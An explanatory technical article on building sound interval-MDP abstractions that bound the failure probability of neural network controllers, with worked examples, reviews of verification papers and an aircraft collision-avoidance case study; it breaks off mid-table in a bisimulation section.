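# Sound finite abstractions of learned agents and the guarantees they can give

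## What is a finite abstraction, and when is its verdict sound?

A finite abstraction is a small mathematical model that stands in for a system too large to examine state by state, called the *concrete* system. Each state of the model represents a group of situations the concrete system can be in, and the model's transitions describe how the system can move from one group to another. The technique comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines instead of only testing for them. Researchers now apply it to learned agents, which are programs, usually neural networks, that acquired their behavior through training and that nobody can check by reading the code. If the model covers everything the agent and its surroundings can do, the concrete system's probability of failure is no higher than the worst failure probability in the model.

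### What test runs leave open

The obvious alternative is to run the agent many times and count the failures. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the basic version, in which a tester draws $n$ random sequences of disturbances, runs the system on each, and divides the number of failures by $n$. The paper calls this method inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. If each run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million runs without a failure.

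A fast simulator can supply three million runs, but it helps less with the other difficulty, the choice of starting points. A failure count estimates the average failure rate over the distribution of starting points the tester sampled. An average of one failure in 10,000 could come from a system that fails at that rate from every starting point, or from one that always crashes from one ten-thousandth of them and never from the rest. If the starting points form a continuum, such as every speed between 26 and 32 meters per second, no finite set of runs can cover them all. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) warn that ruling out failures by sampling can take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

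Better statistics can strengthen the guarantees from testing to some extent. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that the next session of an AI system shows a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. Their upper limit holds with a chosen confidence throughout the test, so a developer can check it after each session and stop when it is low enough without invalidating the guarantee. They also observe that a limit fixed before seeing any data would have to be 1, because unseen failures can always be so numerous, and each so rare, that testing misses nearly all of them. But the inputs must be drawn independently from a fixed deployment distribution, or from another distribution whose relation to it the tester knows. The limit applies to a session drawn from the deployment distribution,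 so it does not cover a user who always starts from the same unusual part of it.

A finite abstraction aims at the stronger statement: from any starting point in a stated region, the failure probability is at most such-and-such.

### Policies, chains and intervals

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) uses a general form, in which a policy takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy depends only on the present state.

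A *Markov chain* is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which depend only on the present state. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent also chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Fixing the agent's policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain. If the agent has memory, the chain's states must include whatever it remembers, since otherwise the probabilities would not depend on the state alone. The chain then needs a separate state for every history, and there are infinitely many histories.

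The safety question usually takes one form: how likely is the system to reach an unsafe state within $k$ steps? Write $F_k(s)$ for that probability, starting from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe, and 0 if $s$ is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise it is the average of the same quantity over the possible next states, with one step fewer to go:

$$F_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,F_{k-1}(s').$$

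For a chain with a few thousand states, a computer fills in this table in moments, starting from $k=0$. But a robot with a position and a velocity has a continuum of states, so its table would need infinitely many rows.

An *interval MDP* (IMDP) is an MDP in which each transition has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. The probabilities can take any values within these limits, as long as they sum to 1 for each state and action. This is possible only if the lower limits sum to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. An IMDP with only one action per state is an interval Markov chain.

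Interval models come from work on specifying probabilistic systems and from planning in artificial intelligence. *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) labels transitions with sets of allowed probabilities, so that a system can be specified without fixing every probability. Interval Markov chains go back to that work. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) presents a model for planning that later authors call an interval MDP. One intended use was aggregation, which puts many states into one group and uses the interval to record how much their transition probabilities differ. The journal version (2000) defines a bounded-parameter MDP as a set of exact MDPs that share the same states and actions.

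### From concrete states to cells

An abstraction begins with a map from concrete states to abstract ones. Cut the region in which the system operates into finitely many pieces, or *cells*, and send each concrete state to the cell that contains it. For a car following another car, one cell might hold every situation with a gap of 8 to 10 meters and a closing speed of 0 to 1 meter per second. Situations within the cell are alike but not identical. A gap of 8.1 meters is likelier to drop below 8 in the next step than a gap of 9.9 meters, so no single probability describes the move to the neighboring cell. An interval can, if it is wide enough for all of them. (Where every state in a cell happens to have the same chances, the intervals shrink to single numbers.)

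An abstraction is *sound* if, for every concrete state in a cell, the true chance of moving to each cell lies within the interval for that move:

$$\check P(c,c')\;\le\;\Pr(\text{next state in }c'\mid s)\;\le\;\hat P(c,c')\qquad\text{for every }s\in c\text{ and every }c'.$$

If the model has actions, the condition must hold for each action. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) gives a more general version, in which each cell and action have a set of allowed probability distributions and the true distribution must belong to that set. A cell must also count as failed if any concrete state in it is unsafe, and the starting cells must cover every possible starting state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) includes both of these requirements in its definition.

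A sound bound must hold for every state in the cell, so an average over the cell is not enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of AI agents on dangerous tasks with ordered milestones. Suppose a hidden coin decides at the outset whether the agent will succeed at every attempt, with probability $r$, or at none. The measured success rate for either milestone from a fresh start is $r$. Treating the milestones as independent gives $r^2$ for the chance of passing two of them in two attempts, but the true chance is $r$. With $r=0.1$, the calculation is too low by a factor of ten. The mistake is to put both outcomes of the coin into one cell and label it with the average, 0.1, when a sound interval for that cell runs from 0 to 1.

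Soundness yields an upper bound on the true failure probability. Let $U_k(c)$ be the highest probability of failing within $k$ steps from cell $c$, over all the probabilities that the intervals allow, with a fresh choice at every step. We show by induction on $k$ that $F_k(s)\le U_k(c)$ for every concrete state $s$ in $c$. With no steps left, this holds because a cell counts as failed if it contains an unsafe state. Now suppose it holds for $k-1$ steps. If $c$ counts as failed, then $U_k(c)=1$ and the bound holds. Otherwise the system moves from $s$ to each cell $c'$ with some true probability, and from there it fails in the remaining steps with probability at most $U_{k-1}(c')$. So $F_k(s)$ is at most the average of the values $U_{k-1}(c')$, weighted by the true probabilities. By soundness, the intervals contain the true probabilities, so this average is at most $U_k(c)$, which is the maximum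 over all allowed choices.

Bacci and Parker prove this theorem for agents whose policies choose at random among actions. Their written proof has a small flaw because it uses the upper limit of every interval at once, and these limits can sum to more than 1, so they may not form a valid probability distribution. The theorem still holds because the argument only requires the true probabilities to be among the allowed ones.

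The proof depends on allowing a fresh choice of probabilities at every step, because a system may enter a cell at one concrete state now and at another on its next visit, with different transition probabilities each time. For this reason, *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) lets an interval chain's probabilities change from step to step. The same fact explains a footnote in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997, put online in 2013) that the original process is generally not a member of the family of small MDPs that the intervals define. Each member has one fixed probability per transition, and the original process may not. The bounds still apply to it soundly. Suilen and colleagues distinguish a static reading of the intervals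 (choose once and keep the choice) from a dynamic one (choose again at every step), and report that the two give the same worst case for long-run rewards in models of this type. Under a step limit, the dynamic reading is the safe one because it includes the static choices as a special case.

### Three states and three steps

Suppose a model has the states Safe, Risky and Failed. From Safe, the system moves to Risky with a probability between 0.05 and 0.10, and otherwise stays there. From Risky, it moves to Failed with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise returns to Safe. Once it reaches Failed, it never leaves. How likely is the system to fail within three steps, starting from Safe?

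*Robust value iteration* finds the answer by working backwards from the last step. At each stage, it finds which of the probabilities allowed by the intervals give the worst result. For intervals, this takes no real search. In the procedure that Suilen and colleagues describe, every successor state first receives its lower limit. To find the highest failure probability, the remaining probability goes to the most dangerous successor until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, until none remains. Reversing the order gives the lowest failure probability. From Safe, the lower limits are 0.05 for Risky and 0.90 for Safe, which leaves 0.05. Risky is the more dangerous successor, so it gets all of the remainder, and the worst-case probabilities are 0.10 for Risky and 0.90 for Safe.

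With one step left, a system in Safe cannot fail, and a system in Risky fails with probability at most 0.2. With two steps left, the worst case from Safe is $0.10\times0.2+0.90\times0=0.02$. From Risky it is still 0.2, because a system that returns to Safe has only one step left and cannot fail in it. With three steps left, the worst case from Safe is

$$0.10\times0.2+0.90\times0.02=0.038.$$

The best case follows the same route with the other ends of the intervals, and comes to $0.05\times0.1+0.95\times0.005=0.00975$.

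| Steps left | Safe, lowest | Safe, highest | Risky, lowest | Risky, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.00975 | 0.038 | 0.1045 | 0.216 |

So the failure probability lies between 0.00975 and 0.038 for every concrete state in the Safe cell. The upper bound follows from soundness alone, but the lower bound also requires that the Failed cell contain only unsafe states. Otherwise a run could enter the cell without failing, and the lower bound may not hold. Both bounds depend on the step limit. Over ten steps, the same intervals give a range from about 0.042 to 0.156. With no limit, both bounds go to 1, because the system keeps returning to Risky and each visit has at least a one-in-ten chance of failure.

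This example involved no choice of action. When an abstraction does have actions, the right calculation depends on what they represent. A designer still looking for a controller can pick the best action in each cell and assume the worst only about the probabilities, as in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026). Someone checking a finished policy with Bacci and Parker's models must assume the worst about both the actions and the probabilities, because the "actions" in those models represent only uncertainty about which part of a cell the system is in. Both calculations are routine, and the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm implement robust value iteration.

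### When the proof fails

Suppose the probability of failure within three steps must be at most 0.05. The upper bound is 0.038, so the system meets the requirement. If the limit were 0.005, the lower bound of 0.00975 would show that the system violates it, provided that the Failed cell is clean. If the limit were 0.02, it would lie between the two bounds, which would then not determine whether the system meets the requirement.

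A system may meet its requirement even when the abstraction leaves the case undecided. Suppose Risky contains some concrete states from which failure follows with probability 0.2, but the system always enters the cell at states where that probability is 0.1. The interval must still extend to 0.2, because soundness covers every state in the cell, including those the system never visits. The true three-step failure probability from Safe is at most $0.10\times0.1+0.90\times0.01=0.019$, so the system meets the requirement of 0.02, but the abstraction cannot show it.

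Intervals also add some imprecision. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) points out that they bound the probability of moving to each cell separately and carry no information about cells taken together. Suppose the next state falls in one of two unsafe cells with a total probability of exactly 0.1 and in one of two safe cells with a total probability of 0.9, but the split within each pair depends on the concrete state. The sound intervals can then be as wide as 0 to 0.1 for each unsafe cell and 0 to 0.9 for each safe cell, which allows a failure probability of 0.2, twice the true value.

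The loosest abstraction lets every transition probability range from 0 to 1. It is sound for any system, but it only guarantees that the system fails with probability at most 1. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but useless. Soundness is therefore easy to achieve, and the hard part is making the intervals narrow. Using smaller cells is the natural way to do this, but Gracia and Lahijanian show that for interval models it does not always tighten the result.

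### What stands behind a number

The figure of 0.038 is computed from two intervals, so its reliability depends heavily on where they came from. One is the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 for the probability of moving from Risky to Failed.

Someone may have derived the interval mathematically, from the agent's policy and an exact model of the surroundings, for every concrete state in the cell. If the other interval was derived the same way, 0.038 is a *proved bound*. It has no confidence level and holds from every starting state in the Safe cell. The proof depends on the model of the surroundings, so it doesn't apply if the real road is more slippery than the modeled one.

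The interval may instead come from data, in which case the bound of 0.038 holds with a stated confidence. Suppose that Risky is a single concrete state and that failure followed about 15% of the recorded visits. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one, 738 independent visits are enough to place the true chance of failure within 0.05 of the observed rate with 95% confidence. This gives the same interval as before, and therefore the same bound, but there is now up to a 5% chance that the interval misses the true value. If the other interval also comes from data, its chance of error adds to this one. Such a result is usually called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. If Risky groups many concrete states together, the visits only measure an average over the states that happened to turn up, whereas soundness requires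 an interval that holds for every state in the group.

Bounds that hold with a stated confidence do not require an abstraction. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to certify whole sets of starting states. The method samples more heavily from regions where violations are likely, corrects for the uneven sampling, and gives bounds that are valid for a finite number of runs. These bounds limit the probability of violation, which is a weaker guarantee than one that covers each starting state separately.

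Readers also tend to focus on confidence levels and overlook the assumptions beneath them, which can matter much more. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten of its test attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, that record certifies, at 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most 1 in 100 of completing the dangerous task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the progress it has made, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was in the test, and the test does not check this assumption.

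An *estimate* comes with neither a proof nor a confidence level. Examples are the failure count divided by the number of runs, and a failure probability computed from a Markov chain that uses single numbers instead of intervals. With the midpoints 0.075 and 0.15 in the three-state model, the three-step failure probability from Safe is about 0.022. This may well be close to the true probability, but the calculation gives no bound on the error.

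## How do interval Markov models bound the failure probability of a neural network controller?

A neural network controller repeatedly reads a machine's state and picks an action, which affects the state it reads next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety, because errors compound over time. A bound on the probability of failure must therefore cover the network and its surroundings together. Bacci and Parker (2022) used an interval MDP to derive such a bound for networks that choose their actions at random.

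In this setting, the network assigns a probability to each of a few actions, and the agent samples one. A known function $E(s,a)$ then gives the next state exactly, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The failure probability from a single starting state can be computed without abstraction, because two actions over 20 steps give only about a million sequences, and a computer can follow every one. Abstraction is needed because the starting region contains infinitely many states, each with slightly different action probabilities along the way.

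### Regions that move with the system

The simplest abstractions lay a fixed grid over the state space. Bacci and Parker instead start from a region that contains the possible starting states and work forwards. For each action, they compute a region that contains every state the action could lead to. That region becomes a new abstract state, and the process repeats up to the step limit. The regions may overlap, and the method needs no computation for parts of the state space that the agent never gets near.

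Each region is a convex polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. To keep the shapes manageable, the user fixes in advance the directions $d_1,d_2,\dots$ in which the faces may point. A box has faces only along the coordinate axes, and an octagon also has diagonal ones. The step from a region $R$ under action $a$ then pushes each face outwards until every successor is inside:

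$$b_i=\max_{s\in R}\,d_i\cdot E(s,a),\qquad R'=\{x: d_i\cdot x\le b_i\text{ for every }i\}.$$

Suppose a car follows another at a gap of 8 to 10 meters, with a closing speed of 0 to 1 meter per second that stays constant for one second. Over that second, each gap shrinks by the closing speed. The smallest box around the results has gaps from 7 to 10 meters and closing speeds from 0 to 1. Its area is 1.5 times that of the true set of results, because it includes impossible cases, such as a gap of 7 meters with a closing speed of 0. An octagon can also limit the sum of the gap and the closing speed to between 8 and 10, which excludes all the impossible cases.

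The bound remains sound when the region includes extra states, because the region still contains every state the system can actually reach. But any extra state can raise the bound, and the next step starts from the enlarged region, so the bound tends to loosen as the horizon grows.

### Bounding the network's outputs over a region

The harder task is to find out which outputs the network can produce across a whole region. The networks here consist mostly of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Interval arithmetic bounds such a network with the least computation, by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. These bounds are sound, but they can be loose because the method does not track how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, somewhere between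 0 and 1, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −1 and 1.

Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's weighted sum $x$ lies somewhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$. A variable $\delta$, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is off or on, and the constraints

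$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z\le u\,\delta,\qquad z\le x-l(1-\delta)$$

force the unit's output $z$ to equal $\max(0,x)$. If $\delta=1$, the second and fourth constraints give $z=x$. If $\delta=0$, the first and third give $z=0$. The inequalities that describe the region go into the same program, and the solver looks for the largest and the smallest value of each output, which makes two problems per action. The answers are exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

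A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has up to 128 of these switches, and therefore up to $2^{128}$ on-off patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns without trying them. In a small region, many units are always on or always off and need no switch, so small regions also take less computation to analyze. The problem is still NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note, and in the worst case the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. Their survey lists newer tools for the same job, including α,β-CROWN, which replaces the units with linear bounds and splits the problem where those bounds are too loose, and Marabou, which searches for an input that violates a stated property. Either could supply limits for an interval model, provided the limits are sound.

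*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe, given a probability distribution over its inputs. That probability is an average over the inputs, so the range cannot serve as a sound interval in an interval Markov model.

### From outputs to action probabilities

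The network's raw outputs are not yet probabilities. A softmax turns them into probabilities by giving action $a$, with output $y_a$, the share $e^{y_a}/\sum_b e^{y_b}$. This share rises with the action's own output and falls as any other output rises. It is therefore highest when the action's own output is at its upper limit $u_a$ and every other output is at its lower limit $l_b$, and lowest the other way round:

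$$\pi_U(a)=\frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a}+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{l_b}},\qquad \pi_L(a)=\frac{e^{l_a}}{e^{l_a}+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{u_b}}.$$

Suppose there are two actions, $a$ and $b$, and that over some region the output for $a$ lies in $[1,2]$ and the output for $b$ in $[0,0.5]$. The highest probability of $a$ is $e^2/(e^2+e^0)\approx0.881$, and the lowest is $e^1/(e^1+e^{0.5})\approx0.622$. The probability of $b$ therefore lies between 0.119 and 0.378.

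Bacci and Parker's formula for the upper limit appears to contain a slip. As printed, it gives 0.731 in this example, but a network with these output ranges can reach 0.881. An interval ending at 0.731 would leave out probabilities the agent may use, so the bound computed from it would not be sound.

Even the correct formula can overestimate the maximum probability of $a$, because it combines the highest output for $a$ with the lowest for $b$, and these may occur at different states. If $b$'s output is always 0.5 where $a$'s is 2, the probability of $a$ there is only about 0.818.

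### Splitting regions where the spread is wide

In the example, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of $a$ differ by 0.259. Bacci and Parker take the largest such difference over all actions, and if it exceeds a threshold set by the user, they split the region in two and bound the network again on each piece. To choose the split, they sample the policy inside the region and look for the one that best separates high probabilities from low ones, using an entropy measure like those used to grow decision trees. They keep splitting until every piece is within the threshold.

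The pieces still belong to one abstract state. The calculation treats each piece as an "action" and takes the worst case over these actions. Each piece also has its own successor regions.

Cutting a region lowers the bound by matching each action's probability with its consequences in each piece, so a narrower spread isn't enough by itself. Suppose $a$ is safe everywhere in the region and $b$ leads to failure everywhere. However finely one cuts the region, the piece where $b$ is most likely still sets the bound, at up to 0.378. Now suppose instead that $b$ is harmless in the left half, where the network picks it with probability up to 0.378, and leads to failure in the right half, where the network picks it with probability at most 0.2. The uncut region has a successor under $b$ that touches the failure states, so the bound is 0.378. Cutting the region in half lowers the bound to 0.2. The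 spread criterion considers only the network's probabilities, so it also cuts regions where the choice of action doesn't affect safety.

### The theorem

Robust value iteration then runs on the finished model. By the soundness theorem given earlier, the real agent fails no more often than the model does in its worst case. The paper writes $\Pr_s(\lozenge^{\le k}\mathit{fail})$ for the failure probability $F_k(s)$, and states the theorem for every abstract state $\hat s$ that contains $s$:

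$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\lozenge^{\le k}\mathit{fail})\;\le\;\Pr\nolimits_{\hat s}^{\max\max}(\lozenge^{\le k}\mathit{fail}).$$

One maximum ranges over the choice of piece in each abstract state, the other over all the probabilities that the intervals allow.

The earlier induction for fixed cells also works when regions overlap, because it requires only that the next state lie in the successor region for the given piece and action.

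### Three small control problems

Bacci and Parker tried the method on three benchmarks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and limiting each run to three hours. In the first, with a horizon of 20 steps, an agent hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing, and fails if the ball comes to rest. In the second, with a horizon of 7 steps, a car follows a vehicle that drives at constant speed and must not run into it. In the third, with a horizon of 6 steps, the agent has to balance a pole upright.

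For the bouncing ball, the upper bound on the failure probability depended heavily on the shape of the regions and on whether the program merged them. When a new region lies wholly inside one already explored, merging uses the larger region in its place. This is sound and saves work, but the smaller region is then assigned the larger one's worst case. The bound was 0.63 using boxes with merging, 0.006 using boxes without merging, and 0 using octagons. The network and the ball were the same throughout, so almost all of the 0.63 came from the abstraction.

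A softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly 0, so every sequence of actions has some chance of occurring. If the bound of 0 is exact, then no sequence of actions can bring the ball to rest within 20 steps, and the same guarantee would hold for an untrained network. If the bound is a small number rounded down to 0, the network's training may have contributed to it.

For cruise control, the bound ranged from 0.62 to 0.031 depending on the settings. For the pendulum, it was 0.057 and took about 70 minutes to compute. These bounds are proved for every starting state in the region, given the equations of motion, but they cover very few steps. Chaining seven-step bounds into a longer one would require showing that the car is back inside the starting region after seven steps.

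### A simpler model for faulty actuators

The interval model grew out of one with exact probabilities. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presented the MOSAIC algorithm for networks that always choose the same action in the same state. The randomness in that model comes from hardware faults. In the experiments, actions were "sticky", meaning that each one was executed twice with probability 0.2 and once otherwise.

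An ordinary MDP is enough when the fault probabilities are known and do not depend on the state, because the only thing left to determine is which action the network takes in each state. MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network chooses a given action and positive if it doesn't, and then bounds that output over a box. If the upper bound is below 0, the network takes the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is above 0, it takes it nowhere in the box. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the box and checks each half. Some boxes will always straddle the boundary between two actions, so the splitting has to stop at a chosen precision, and a sound model must allow both actions in the boxes that are still undecided. This approach doesn't work for a policy that chooses actions at random, because its action probabilities usually vary throughout a box and not just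 across a boundary, so the 2022 method needs intervals.

MOSAIC bounds the network more loosely than a mixed-integer program does. If a unit's weighted sum $x$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, MOSAIC allows any output that is at least 0, at least $x$, and at most $u(x-l)/(u-l)$. With $l=-1$ and $u=3$, this allows an output of up to 0.75 at $x=0$, where the real output is 0. Smaller boxes narrow this gap, so halving the boxes also makes up for the loose bounds.

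The tests covered a pendulum, with two state variables, and a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four. Both networks had three layers of 64 units, and both tests used a horizon of seven steps. The pendulum model began with up to about 160,000 abstract states and reached about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the starting regions that had not yet been shown to be safe. The cart model had up to about 75,000 states. On a desktop computer, the runs took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The upper bound on the failure probability was 0 in part of the pendulum's starting region, and further splitting enlarged the area with low bounds. The bounds show a user which parts of the starting region certainly meet a given safety requirement.

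### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) studied a more practical problem in *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers*. Their networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. They are loosely modeled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large numerical table. A network can replace such a table using about a thousandth of the memory, but nobody can inspect the network entry by entry.

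Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 units. The inputs are the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, and the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which they are also within 100 feet vertically. The model advances in one-second steps. At each step, the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. To represent a delayed reaction, the model has the pilot follow the previous advisory instead of the current one. Under an alert, the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

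Katz and colleagues divide the state space into fixed cells. For each cell $c$, a verification tool called ReluVal finds a set $A_c$ of advisories that includes every one the network could give there. Each advisory $a$ has a few random outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$, and outcome $i$ can land the aircraft in any of a set of cells $C_i$. The calculation sends the whole of $p_i$ to the most dangerous of them:

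$$U(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\;\sum_i p_i\,\max_{c'\in C_i}U(c').$$

This avoids the double counting that separate intervals allow, because only one cell in $C_i$ receives $p_i$. *Beyond Interval MDPs* generalizes this idea. Its set-valued and multi-interval MDPs limit the probability of reaching clusters of cells, and they give provably tighter results than interval MDPs on the same partition.

The bound can be loose for two reasons: the network might give several advisories within one cell, and the calculation assumes the worst-case choice of landing cell. The program deals with the advisories first, by running the network at the corners of each cell and splitting the cell if the corners disagree, without calling the verification tool. This cut the preparatory stage of the full problem to about 11 minutes, from an estimated four and a half hours with a uniform grid, but the bound was still 1.0.

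The bound fell only when the program also split cells according to the danger of the cells they could lead to. While computing the failure probabilities, it compares the most and least dangerous cells that one outcome can reach, and splits the starting cell if their danger differs by more than a threshold. In a reduced version of the problem, with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, the highest bound 40 seconds before the encounter changed as follows.

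| What triggers a split | Threshold | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible advisories | none | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| The same, plus difference between landing cells | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| The same | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| The same, plus difference between advisories | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

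Every row is for the same networks and aircraft. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells. The splits were concentrated in a narrow band of states from which a collision was imminent, and most of the state space stayed coarse. Bacci and Parker's spread criterion cannot concentrate splits in this way, because it ignores how dangerous the successors are.

On the full problem, Katz and colleagues bounded the probability of a near collision at 0.0605 for every state 40 seconds ahead of the encounter. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. They also ran 1,000 simulations from each of a range of starting points, and in level flight the simulated collision rates were slightly below the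 bound. Slack in the abstraction is therefore probably not the main reason the bound is so high. A six percent chance of a near collision would be unacceptable in service, but this bound is for the worst starting point in a deliberately pessimistic model of how pilots respond. Early on, the work also exposed an error in how the networks' policy had been generated.

### Successors

Some later work makes the network easier to analyze by changing how it is trained. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, divide the continuous state space into finitely many "decision units" before training and train the network on the units instead of on exact states. The network then gives the same action probabilities throughout a unit, so a single run per unit finds them without a mixed-integer program or softmax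 bounds, and an ordinary MDP suffices again. Only the environment's dynamics still need to be over-approximated, as Zhang argues for this style of training in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Yang and colleagues also reuse abstract states to slow the growth of the model. They report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method gave, with less computation. The method only works if the agent is trained this way from the start, so it can't be used to verify an existing network.

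*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) argues that Bacci and Parker's methods work poorly on networks with many layers and neurons. Its own method doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the user must supply an MDP of the environment with discrete states, which the program can feed to the policy one by one. The method therefore doesn't cover continuous state spaces.

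*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) also removes the limit on the number of steps and bounds the probability that a system ever becomes unsafe. The state variables are bounded integers, the policy is a ReLU network that picks one action per state, and the environment may include both chance and choices about which nothing is known. Given a list of linear conditions such as $x+y\le1$, an abstract state groups all the states that satisfy the same ones. The list starts with the condition that defines "unsafe", and the program adds conditions as it examines failures found in the abstraction. In experiments, the method produced informative upper and lower bounds, while general-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the same systems when given encodings of them.

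Other researchers have applied the models in new settings. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an interval MDP for systems that steer by camera. Its probability bounds are confidence intervals computed from data, so its guarantees are statistical. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies model checking to networks that generate sequences and describes MOSAIC as closely related work.

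Certificates are an alternative that needs no finite model. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes formal abstractions as sound and automatic, but recommends them only where they fit the problem and uses certificates instead. For safety, a certificate is a function $V$ on the concrete states that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from any safe state to the next. The failure probability $F_k(s)$ is then at most $V(s)$ for every horizon $k$. With no steps left, $F_0(s)\le V(s)$ by the first two conditions. With $k$ steps left, $F_k(s)$ at a safe state is the average of $F_{k-1}$ over the next states. Since $F_{k-1}\le V$, this is at most the average of $V$ over those states, which is at most $V(s)$ by the third condition.

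In *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network as a certificate of this general kind, for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid danger. The trained certificate may be wrong, so a program has to check its conditions over the whole continuous state space by dividing the space into cells and bounding both networks on each. Badings and colleagues identify this division into cells as the main bottleneck.

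## When can two states be treated as one?

If all the states within each cell behave alike, an abstraction gives the exact failure probability instead of a bound. *Bisimulation* makes "behave alike" precise. As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup recount in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004, put online in 2012), Larsen and Skou introduced the probabilistic version in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig applied it to MDPs in 2003 to replace a large MDP with a smaller equivalent one.

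A bisimulation is a way of sorting states into classes. Any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same class must carry the same label (such as "safe" or "failed"), earn the same rewards if the model has rewards, and satisfy

$$P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a)\qquad\text{for every action }a\text{ and every class }C.$$

The condition refers to the classes it defines, so more than one sorting can satisfy it. Putting every state in its own class always works, but it doesn't reduce the number of states. The useful sorting is the coarsest one that satisfies the condition, and two states are *bisimilar* if it puts them in the same class.

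### Splitting until nothing changes

The coarsest sorting comes from a simple procedure. Begin with one class per label, split any class whose members have different chances of moving to some class, and repeat until no class needs splitting. Here is a chain with four safe states and one failed state, F:

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
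| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

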